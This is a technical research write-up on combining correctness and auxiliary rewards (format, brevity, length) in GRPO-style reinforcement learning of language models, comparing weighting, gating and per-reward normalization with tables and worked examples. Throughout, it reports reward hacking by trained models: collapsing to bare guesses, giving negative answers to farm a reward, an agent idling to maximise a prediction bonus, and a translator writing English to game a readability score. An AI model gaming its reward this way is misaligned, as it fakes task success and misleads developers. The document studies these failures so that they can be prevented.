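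In the run that rewarded format alone, accuracy fell from 23% to under 3%, so the model could have earned the format reward without solving anything. The correctness reward was enough to prevent that. There was only one run of each kind, and each used 100 training problems.

### What separates the two outcomes

The clearest difference between cases where an easy reward displaces a hard one and cases where it doesn't is whether a correct response can also earn the easy reward. A correct response can nearly always include tags, but it can't be negative on most problems or short on hard ones. Yuan and colleagues' third task fits the pattern, since its rewards could be earned together. They rewarded open-ended responses for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and a trained model's scores for these qualities tended to rise and fall together. Training on the plain sum of the scores improved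 all three qualities in both of the models they trained.

In Yuan and colleagues' math runs, the format reward conflicted with correctness because long solutions hit the token limit before closing their tags. A developer can't tell from a reward's name whether this will happen, but can check in advance by measuring how often long responses lose the format point and whether those responses would have been correct with a higher token limit.

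The model's starting ability also matters. Yuan and colleagues used the same three-part sum on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which began with an average accuracy of 8.5%. Its accuracy rose to 15.9%, and its format score rose from 19.9 to 97.8. It had much less accuracy to lose than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. Some of the DeepSeek model's gain may come from finishing more of its responses.

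The training algorithm can also change the outcome. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on the same summed reward with Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO, it finished at 54.3%, barely below its starting point. These are single runs, so the difference could partly be luck.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the plain sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward for responses under 128 tokens. The model learned to reason within the limit and got 55% to 62% of problems right, compared with 76.6% when trained on correctness alone. They also trained it with a second rule, which has a different formula but gives every response exactly the same advantage as the plain sum. In that run, the model collapsed into bare guesses of six to eight tokens and got 26% to 29% right. Since the two rules are equivalent, the difference between the runs must have been due to chance.

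A run can also look healthy for a long time before it fails. When Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B, their largest model, for correct answers and for negative ones, its accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. If they had stopped earlier, summing the rewards would have seemed harmless.

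## Weights and gates: changing how the rewards are combined

Nearly all the runs that lost accuracy added their rewards with fixed weights. This rule is the easiest thing to try fixing first, because a developer can change it without modifying the checkers or the training algorithm. The developer can drop the format reward, reduce its weight, adjust the weights during training, reward only responses that pass both checks, or reward format only when the answer is correct, which is called a gate.

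The first table shows the advantages these rules produce for the three groups of four responses worked by hand earlier, assuming the checker finds every answer. The mixed group contains (1,0), (1,1), (1,1) and (0,1). The all-correct group has one badly formatted response, and the all-wrong group has one well-formatted response.

| Rule | Mixed: (1,0) | Mixed: (0,1) | All correct: (1,0) | All wrong: (0,1) |
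|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | −0.87 | −0.87 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Sum, format weight 0.1 | +0.36 | −1.49 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Both required | −0.87 | −0.87 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Gate, weight 1 | −0.26 | −1.31 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Gate, weight 0.2 | +0.26 | −1.48 | −1.5 | 0 |

Rewarding correctness alone is the only rule that avoids both errors in every group. Every rule that gives any reward for format assigns −1.5 to the badly formatted response when all the answers are correct.

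Li and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models under most of these rules, which allows a direct comparison, but they rewarded brevity and negative answers rather than format. The second table shows the share of new math problems that each model solved at least once in four tries.

| Easy reward | Model | Correctness only | Plain sum | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Both required | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
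| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.453 |
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.616 | 0.051 | 0.632 |

### Leaving format out of the reward

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* drops the format reward because it seemed unnecessary. With the paper's prompt, even the base model often produced well-formatted responses, and the share of these rose quickly once training began. The prompt explains the tags and then opens the reasoning section, so the model starts writing inside it. Preliminary experiments also showed that complicated rewards left room for reward hacking.

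Their correctness reward still reinforces some formatting, because it is computed only from the text between "answer" tags. A response therefore earns that reward only if it uses those tags and the answer inside them is correct.

Their 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a DeepSeek model trained from the same base, with a tenth as many training steps. It scored 48.1% to DeepSeek's 47.0% on AIME 2024, 92.2% to 91.6% on MATH-500, and 55.5% to 55.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper concludes that a minimal reward is "not only sufficient but optimal". The results support "sufficient", but they don't establish "optimal", because the team didn't run the same setup with a format reward added. The comparison with DeepSeek doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, since the team also used Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO, its own collection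 of 129,000 problems, and 64 responses per prompt.

Filtering the problems may also have helped. The team removed problems that a model never solved in a test beforehand, so correct answers in tags were likely to appear early and reinforce the format. A model that rarely solves its training problems, or rarely uses the tags, would learn the format much more slowly.

Leaving out an auxiliary reward also sacrifices some of the quality it measures. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correctness alone, its responses still shrank to an average of 310 tokens. But only 11.8% were both correct and under 200 tokens, compared with 33.2% when training also rewarded brevity through a gate.

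### Turning the weight down

Giving format a smaller weight than correctness may barely change how the model behaves. Liu and colleagues tested smaller weights with a length reward, training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer math problems within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by less than half a percentage point at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

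They attribute this to the gap in difficulty, since a model will learn to get an easy reward even when that reward has a lower weight. Under GRPO, the cancellation of weights within groups probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their own method, which normalizes each reward separately before applying the weights.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model did not exploit the easy reward for negative answers at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model did. They then trained the smaller model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the easy reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% accuracy.

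Their simplified model of safe responses and serious attempts suggests why no single weight works everywhere. The next table covers the case where no response can earn both rewards. It gives the largest weight on the easy reward for which training still ends in serious attempts. The weight on correctness is 1, and a serious attempt succeeds with probability ρ.

| ρ | GRPO, starting with 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% safe responses | No division by the standard deviation |
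|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | anything below 1 | anything below 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | none found | 0.3 |

When ρ was 0.2 or less, the safe response won at every weight tested, down to 0.001, even when serious attempts made up 85% of responses at the start. On problems this hard, many groups contain no successes, and the weight cancels in those groups. A training set usually includes some very hard problems, so a single weight is unlikely to work for all of them.

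The most extreme example comes from an agent rather than a math model. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models to do household tasks in a text simulator. Finishing a task earned 10 points. At every step, the model also predicted what it would observe next and earned a reward equal to a weight times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These changes telescope, so the prediction rewards can add up to no more than the weight over an episode. At a weight of 0.1, that is 1% of the reward for finishing the task.

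Without the prediction reward, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 49.5% of the time. With it, the success rate ended at 0% or 1%, whether the weight was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly, used up all 50 steps and finished nothing. (The title refers to a puzzle about minds that try to minimize surprise: why don't they just sit in a dark room?)

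The weight canceled whenever every attempt in a group failed. The setup made this worse by comparing up to 200 individual steps at once, which raises the largest possible advantage to about 14, compared with 1.5 in a group of four. Wang measured advantages of 7 to 9 at all three weights. As the agent became more predictable, it succeeded less often, so more groups had no successes.

Gradually reducing the reward's weight to zero didn't prevent collapse, except in one run that removed the reward early, before performance had started to fall. That run finished at 40.1%. No agent recovered after collapsing.

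Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to 51.6%. But a run that also left out the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward didn't help even when it was harmless. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run each, though the collapse occurred at three model sizes.

A format reward can be less dangerous than the prediction reward, which kept varying from step to step. A model can soon earn a format reward every time, which leaves no differences to amplify. Wang tested a reward of this sort, given for stating high confidence. The agent soon earned it almost everywhere, and success stayed at 49.5%. A format reward becomes riskier if some responses keep missing it, for instance when long solutions hit the token limit.

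Leaving out the division ensures that a small format weight has only a small effect, but then the model may not learn the format. In a tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. A small Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO used the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it averaged 0% over five runs, though its accuracy was almost the same.

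### Letting the weights change during training

Yuan and colleagues try to avoid choosing a weight in advance. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, tracks each reward's recent average μᵢ, its standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in its average, Δᵢ. From these it computes three signals:

- **Shortfall:** Sᵢ = softplus(k_s × (μ̄ − μᵢ)), where μ̄ is the average of all the μᵢ. It is large when a reward lags behind the others.
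- **Volatility:** Vᵢ = 1 + k_v × σᵢ/μᵢ. It is large when scores vary a lot relative to their average.
- **Progress:** Pᵢ = softplus(−k_p × Δᵢ). It is large when a reward has stalled or is falling.

The constants k set how strongly each signal counts, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) keeps the result positive. With K rewards, the weight of reward i is

wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ

so the weights always average 1. Suppose correctness averages 0.3 and format 0.9, k_s is 5, and the other two signals are equal. Correctness gets a weight of 1.79 and format 0.21. In the mixed group, the correct but badly formatted response then gets +0.33 instead of −0.87.

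The all-correct and all-wrong groups don't change at all. With two rewards, any positive format weight cancels there, however cleverly the method chose it.

The formula gives correctness no priority over format. If a model were right 90% of the time but well formatted only 30% of the time, the weights would swap, and a wrong answer in good format would score 1.79, while a correct answer in bad format would score 0.21. The method lets developers build in a fixed preference for some rewards, and those worried about under-crediting would need to do so.

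Yuan and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed weights on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used the rewards for correctness, format and length that had caused the model to stop producing long reasoning. The scores are averages over three math benchmarks.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

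The adaptive weights prevented the collapse and left the model slightly more accurate than when it started, but its format and length scores were lower, mostly on hard problems. On AIME, switching from fixed to adaptive weights raised accuracy from 6.8% to 32.0% and lowered the format score from 93.4 to 42.7. Many of these responses probably reached the token limit before finishing the problem.

The fixed weights have a higher average across the three scores, 75.4 against 66.8, and would be better if all three mattered equally. The adaptive weights are clearly better for someone who wants correct answers. Two simpler schemes, each based on a single statistic, kept the format score above 95 but reached only 43.5% and 51.2% accuracy, below the untrained model.

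Adaptive weights helped much less where fixed weights had done little damage. A DeepSeek math model reached 18.6% accuracy with adaptive weights and 15.9% with fixed ones, and both runs scored above 97 on format. In one of the citation tasks, adaptive weights raised Qwen's correctness score from 58.8 to 63.9 and its citation quality score from 82.8 to 89.6.

### Requiring both checks to pass

A stricter rule takes the minimum of the two scores, so a response earns 1 only if it is both correct and well formatted. For pass-or-fail checks, this is a logical AND. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well formatted, which removes the direct over-crediting.

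The AND rule under-credits correct answers in bad format the most, because it scores them the same as complete failures. In the mixed and all-correct groups, it gives the same advantages as the plain sum, but in other groups it can do worse. If a group contains (1,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (0,0), the plain sum gives the badly formatted correct response an advantage of +0.26, while the AND rule gives it −0.5. If the only correct response in a group is badly formatted, the AND rule gives no signal.

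Li and colleagues found that the AND rule also failed to protect accuracy, even though their theorem about symmetric rules doesn't cover it. With the brevity reward, both Qwen models ended up writing nine-token guesses, as they had under the plain sum. In the simplified model, a safe response and a serious attempt each earn both rewards with probability η. The AND rule therefore gives them the same average reward, so training doesn't favor the serious attempt. In the real runs, few correct solutions fit within 200 tokens at first, and longer ones earned nothing, while a short guess sometimes earned a point.

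The reward for negative answers failed in a different way. On the 95% of problems whose answer isn't negative, every response scored 0, so these problems had no effect on training. The smaller model learned slowly from the remaining 5%. The larger one began giving negative answers 76% of the time, which raised its reward on that 5% and didn't lower it on the rest.

Format should cause less trouble, because a correct solution can usually earn the format reward too. The main drawback of the AND rule is then slow learning at the start, when many correct answers go unrewarded because their format is wrong.

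### Paying for format only when the answer is correct

A gate keeps the reward for correctness and adds the format reward only to correct responses:

reward = correctness + w × correctness × format

A wrong answer scores 0 in any format, while a correct answer scores 1, plus a bonus of w if it is well formatted. Developers can also give correctness priority with constraints or lexicographic objectives, which change the optimization problem instead of the score.

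Liu and colleagues used this rule for their length reward, rewarding a response under 4,000 tokens only if it was correct. The table compares this version with the ordinary length reward, under GRPO and under their own method of separate normalization. All figures are percentages.

| Algorithm | Length reward paid to | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
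|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| GRPO | all short responses | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO | correct short responses | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 |
| Separate normalization | all short responses | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.9 |
| Separate normalization | correct short responses | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.3 |

The gate raised AIME accuracy under both algorithms, from 53.1% to 57.7% in the better case, but more responses exceeded the length limit. Under GRPO, the AIME gain didn't raise average accuracy across the five benchmarks, because accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four. So the gate alone did little here beyond loosening the length limit. The ungated sum hadn't caused a collapse, so the gate had less to fix.

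Gating the length reward also made the weights more useful. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the gated reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of responses over the length limit rose steadily on both MATH and AIME, as a developer would expect.

Verma gated the extra rewards for a search agent after the plain sum had lowered its accuracy. The agent's correctness score, F1, measures how much its answer overlaps with the reference and can take any value from 0 to 1. The reward is

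F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other terms)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate, F1 × σ(F1), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match.

Verma argues for a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need this because it never differentiates the reward. The smooth gate's practical benefit is that a nearly correct answer earns part of the extra reward, but multiplying by F1 alone would do that too. With a pass-or-fail correctness score, Verma's gate is always 0 or 0.73, so it works like any other gate with a fixed weight.

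Most of the terms Verma gated are penalties for bad searches. The gate cancels them when the answer is wrong, so an agent that searches badly is penalized for it only if it answers correctly.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking and that a comparison run without it did worse, but how much the gate raised accuracy is uncertain. The best gated agent averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma could not reconcile the two results. The ungated agent had averaged about 26.8%, between those two figures, before its decline.

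### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, Trust-Anchored Gating, which first chooses the reward that everything else should depend on, called the anchor. If the anchor is correctness and the other reward is format, the formula is

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × format) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the gating weight. A correct, well-formatted response scores 1, a correct but badly formatted one scores 1/(1 + λ), and a wrong one scores 0. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as the gated reward that Liu and colleagues used, so under GRPO the two give identical advantages when λ equals w.

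Li and colleagues prove the reverse of their earlier theorem. In the simplified model, with correctness as the anchor and any positive λ, an idealized version of GRPO drives the probability of the serious attempt toward 1 from any starting mix, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. The proof is the earlier one with the roles swapped. A response that earns only the easy reward now scores 0, the lowest possible reward, and a serious attempt earns on average (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ) more than a safe response.

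In the example where the safe response took 10,235 updates to become dominant under the plain sum, the gate made the serious attempt dominant after 395 updates. The theorem also covers λ = 0, which is training on correctness alone, so it shows only that the gate does no lasting harm in this model. Whether to use one depends on what the extra reward adds.

With a gated brevity reward, the two Qwen models scored 0.453 and 0.581, a few points below correctness-only training, but their responses were 33% and 44% shorter. When Li and colleagues rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, the gated models solved at least as many programming problems as the correctness-only models, and their programs ran about a tenth faster. On the smaller Qwen model, single-try accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

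The Llama models lost more accuracy. Both reached 76.6% on a single try after correctness-only training, but 65.7% and 62.7% with a gated brevity reward.

Gated training also produced many short, wrong responses, even though these received no reward. They made up 38.6% of the smaller Qwen model's responses, compared with about 7% after correctness-only training. A model can't predict with certainty whether its answer will be right, so it probably learned to be brief in general. For the same reason, a format reward given only for correct answers would teach the model to format its wrong answers too, which would be harmless.

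To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far it drifts from the original model. They sample responses from each copy and calculate how much more likely each token is under the copy than under the original. The reward with the smallest average drift becomes the anchor. The idea is that exploiting an easy reward requires unusual behavior, such as nine-token answers to math problems. Correctness caused less drift in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 2.8 to 23.

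Li and colleagues didn't try this test with a format reward, where it could choose the wrong anchor. A model that already follows the format most of the time has to change very little to earn the full format reward, so format might cause the smaller drift and become the anchor. The gate would then reward correctness only in well-formatted responses. With a gating weight of 10, this is the same as Sarangi and Salam's rule, apart from scale. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the test.

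### What a gate leaves unsolved

A gate removes the direct reward for wrong answers in good format, but it can still penalize correct answers in bad format. In the all-correct group, the badly formatted response gets −1.5 at every positive gating weight.

In the mixed group, the weight matters. With λ = 1, the rewards are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.625, so the badly formatted correct response falls below it and gets −0.26. With λ = 0.2, its reward rises to 0.83 against a mean of 0.71, and its advantage is +0.26. In general, a correct but badly formatted response is above the mean when

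λ × (share both correct and in good format) < (share of wrong answers)

The corresponding condition for a weighted sum has the share of all well-formatted responses on the left, which is at least as large. A gate can therefore have a somewhat higher weight before it penalizes correct answers, up to 0.5 in the mixed group compared with 0.33 for the sum. But as wrong answers become rare, any positive λ eventually fails the condition.

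With a gate, the model also learns format slowly when it can't yet solve the problems. It needs at least two correct responses in the same group, one well formatted and one not, to learn anything about format. If every response in the group is wrong, all the rewards are 0. If only one is correct, it gets the same advantage whether its format is good or bad.

If the model solves 20% of its problems, about half of the groups contain two or more correct responses. If it solves 1%, fewer than 0.3% of groups do. The plain sum avoids this problem because it also rewards good format in wrong answers, but it over-credits those answers.

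Verma also warns that a gate stops reward hacking but can leave a model with no reward to start from. The suggested remedies are to train the model on example responses first, give partial credit, or begin with easier problems. Example responses seem best suited to teaching format, since they can show the layout without rewarding wrong answers. Training on format alone would also teach the tags quickly, but it would have to be brief because accuracy fell so far in the format-only run on grade-school math.

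## Separate advantages for separate rewards

A gate stops rewarding good format in wrong answers, but it still gives the badly formatted response in the all-correct group an advantage of −1.5, because GRPO adds the rewards before comparing totals within the group. Several methods keep the same scores but change how the advantage is calculated. Most of them calculate a separate advantage for each reward, with mixed results.

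### GRPO follows the reward that varies most

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly GRPO's advantage tracks each reward in a sum. Let R be the total of the rewards R₁ to R_K, let s be its standard deviation, and let sₖ be the standard deviation of reward k alone. In a very large group:

- The advantage is A = (R − mean) / s, so its own standard deviation is 1.
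- The covariance of Rₖ with A is (sₖ² + Xₖ) / s, where Xₖ adds up the covariances of Rₖ with all the other rewards.
- Dividing by the two standard deviations, sₖ and 1, turns the covariance into a correlation:

Corr(Rₖ, A) = (sₖ² + Xₖ) / (s × sₖ)

If the rewards are unrelated, Xₖ is zero and the correlation is sₖ/s. The reward with the larger spread then has more influence, whatever its importance.

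Suppose a model solves 10% of its problems and formats 50% of its responses correctly. If a share p of responses earn a pass-or-fail reward, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 for correctness and 0.5 for format. If the two rewards are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.58, so an advantage computed from the sum has a correlation of 0.51 with correctness and 0.86 with format. Once the model formats 99% of its responses correctly, format hardly varies, and the correlation with correctness rises to 0.95.

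If two rewards conflict, training can lower one of them, which is worse than leaving it unimproved. This tends to happen to the first reward when the correlation between the two is below −s₁/s₂, where s₁ is the smaller spread, because the formula then gives a negative number for that reward.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

MO-GRPO gives every reward its own mean and standard deviation within the group and adds the results:

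A = Σₖ (Rₖ − meanₖ) / sₖ

If two rewards have correlation z, the advantage now has correlation √((1 + z)/2) with each of them. This is 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, and it is never negative.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a neural network's score for how well a translation matches a reference, and the other was a formula for the readability of Japanese text. The readability scores varied more. On literary texts, for instance, Llama-3.2-3B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.204 for readability and 0.065 for BLEURT. (These spreads are across different texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a group.)

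The table shows the results for Llama. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's. "No division" is Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
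| No division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. When asked for an easily readable Japanese translation of a sentence about technology and working from home, it wrote in English that "our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which the readability formula scored at 0.99.

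The same thing happened with translations into Chinese. The untrained Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its translations. The share rose to 68.7% under GRPO and 70.7% under GRPO without the division, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

Combining rewards only partly explains this failure, because the readability score was itself faulty and accepted English as excellent Japanese. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, GRPO's failures fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In another test, they also prevented the hacking by estimating each reward's mean and spread once, before training, and keeping those values fixed. A sensible fixed scale can therefore provide much of MO-GRPO's benefit, although the right scale varied between types of text. With Qwen2.5-7B, even plain GRPO showed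 no clear trade-off.

Equal influence also has a drawback when two rewards conflict. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality score that tends to be higher for long responses with a reward for matching the length of a reference. Training Qwen with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues call staying near the original model the best behavior in such a case, which is reasonable if the two rewards matter equally. But a developer who cares mainly about quality would gain very little from the training.

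### What separate normalization does to the worked groups

In the mixed group, with profiles (1,0), (1,1), (1,1) and (0,1), the calculation is:

- The correctness scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which give advantages of +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5.
- The format scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which give −1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5.
- The sums are −1, +1, +1 and −1.

The correct but badly formatted response and the wrong one both get an advantage of −1.0. They were also tied under GRPO, at −0.87, so the change only makes the penalty slightly larger. In the all-correct and all-wrong groups, only format varies, so the advantages are still −1.5 and +1.5.

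MO-GRPO also prevents developers from limiting the format reward's influence with a small weight, as they can in GRPO. It divides each reward by its own spread, so multiplying a reward by a constant has no effect. Ichihara and colleagues present this as a benefit because developers don't have to tune the scales, but a developer who sets a format weight of 0.1 does so on purpose. In the mixed group, GRPO with that weight gives the badly formatted correct response an advantage of +0.36, while MO-GRPO gives it −1.0 at any positive weight.

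GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, solves this by applying the weights after normalizing:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_K A_K

Here Aₖ is the advantage calculated from reward k alone. GDPO then subtracts the mean of A over the whole training batch and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so the batch mean is zero and this step only rescales them. Liu and colleagues added it to keep the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and without it some of their runs failed to converge.

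The GDPO paper's main argument for the method is that it preserves differences between responses that GRPO erases. In the paper's example, two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response earns neither. GRPO gives the responses advantages of ±0.71 whether the other response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for both, before normalizing across the batch.

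GDPO cannot always recover a lost contrast, though. In Liu and colleagues' group of three, two responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, although Liu and colleagues write that its advantages would be nonzero. The first reward contributes +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and the second contributes the opposite. Li and colleagues prove that, for groups of any size, separate normalization gives every response an advantage of zero if each response earns exactly one of two rewards. A group with one correct response in bad format and three wrong ones in good format therefore still gives no training signal.

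Finer distinctions don't have to favor the correct response either. The table compares two groups of 16 responses, with both rewards weighted equally. In the first group, half the responses are correct and only one, a correct one, is badly formatted. The second group is the reverse, with half the responses well formatted and only one, a badly formatted one, correct.

| Group of 16 | Method | Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format |
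|---|---|---|---|
| Format errors rare | GRPO | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Format errors rare | Separate normalization | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| Correct answers rare | GRPO | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Correct answers rare | Separate normalization | +2.78 | +0.72 |

Separate normalization magnifies the effect of whichever outcome is rare. On hard problems, the rare outcome is usually a correct answer, so the method gives it much more credit than a well-formatted wrong one. Late in training, the rare outcome is often a formatting mistake, and a correct answer that contains one gets almost four times the penalty of a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues measure the method's precision by counting the distinct advantages it can produce, but advantages can be distinct and still be in the wrong order.

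### Better tool calls

GDPO did well in the experiment closest to this report's subject, because the experiment combined a correctness reward with a format reward. Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and groups of four responses. The format reward required tags for reasoning, tool calls and the final response in the right order. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, based on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. All results for the trained models are averages over five runs.

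| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No division | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Both measures improved on both models. The gains over GRPO are modest, but they are averaged over five runs, which is better evidence than most comparisons in this field have. The two rewards hardly conflict on this task, because a model can always put a correct tool call between the right tags.

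When the second reward was for staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO again beat GRPO on AIME with all three models tested. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. However, all three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before, by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, and under GRPO it started falling again after about 400 steps.

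GDPO's pass rate was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four programming test sets when the models were trained with one reward for passing tests and another for short correct programs. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often.

### Leaving out the division

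Dr. GRPO makes a smaller change. Its advantage is the reward minus the group mean. Within a group, this multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number, so their signs and any ties stay the same. But it changes how much each group counts relative to the others. A group whose rewards differ by 0.2 now has a fifth of the influence of one whose rewards differ by 1.

The table shows what this does to a small format weight. The GDPO figures leave out the batch step, which needs other groups.

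| Method | Format weight | Mixed: (1,0) | Mixed: (0,1) | All correct: (1,0) | All wrong: (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| GRPO | 0.2 | +0.21 | −1.47 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| No division | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| No division | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| GDPO | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| GDPO | 0.2 | +0.2 | −1.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

GRPO cancels the format reward's weight in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. Dr. GRPO and GDPO keep it, so at a weight of 0.2 they penalize a missing tag among correct answers about a fifth as much as a wrong answer in the mixed group. Both methods still get the signs of the advantages wrong in those two groups, but they keep the errors small.

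GDPO protects less than the table suggests. If nearly every group in a batch contained only correct answers, all the advantages in the batch would be proportional to the format weight. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation in the final step would then cancel the weight again.

A model also learns little from a reward whose weight stays small. In the tool-calling test, the model trained with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, never learned the format, even though its correctness reward in training rose as high as GDPO's. Format was worth 1 point, while correctness scores spanned 6 points, and only about one group in six would have contained any well-formatted response at the start. GRPO magnifies format differences in groups where the correctness scores are nearly equal. This magnification penalizes correct answers heavily, but it is probably how the GRPO model learned the format. With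 a larger format weight, the Dr. GRPO model might have learned it too, but the comparison used the original scores.

### Letting correctness choose the sign

Yan and colleagues, who tried to prove that correct responses can get negative advantages, also designed a rule to prevent it. In GDEPO, correctness alone sets the sign of the advantage, and the auxiliary rewards set its size. For each response, the rule adds up the auxiliary scores and rescales the total so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result q. If all the totals are equal, q is 0.5 for everyone. Then:

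- A correct response gets an advantage of q.
- A wrong response gets −(1 − q).

The rule applies only while the share of correct responses is at or below a threshold τ, which lies between 0 and 1. Above it, GDEPO goes back to the ordinary GRPO calculation, on the reasoning that a model which usually succeeds can afford to work on style. (The printed formula for this case includes only the auxiliary rewards, although the text describes standard GRPO.)

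The formula gives a signal of exactly 0 to the correct proof with the lowest auxiliary total in the group and to the wrong proof with the highest. Yan and colleagues are therefore not quite right that every correct proof gets a positive signal and every wrong one a negative signal.

With a pass-or-fail format reward, these extremes are common. If τ is at least 0.75, the advantages in the mixed group are 0, +1, +1 and 0. The badly formatted correct response and the well-formatted wrong one are tied again, now at zero, so training penalizes neither. Giving every advantage a minimum size, such as 0.5, would separate them.

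The sign rule removes over-crediting where success is rare. In the all-wrong group, the well-formatted response gets 0 instead of +1.5, and the others get −1. The rule never applies to the all-correct group, because a success rate of 100% is above any threshold below 1, so the badly formatted response still gets −1.5 and remains under-credited.

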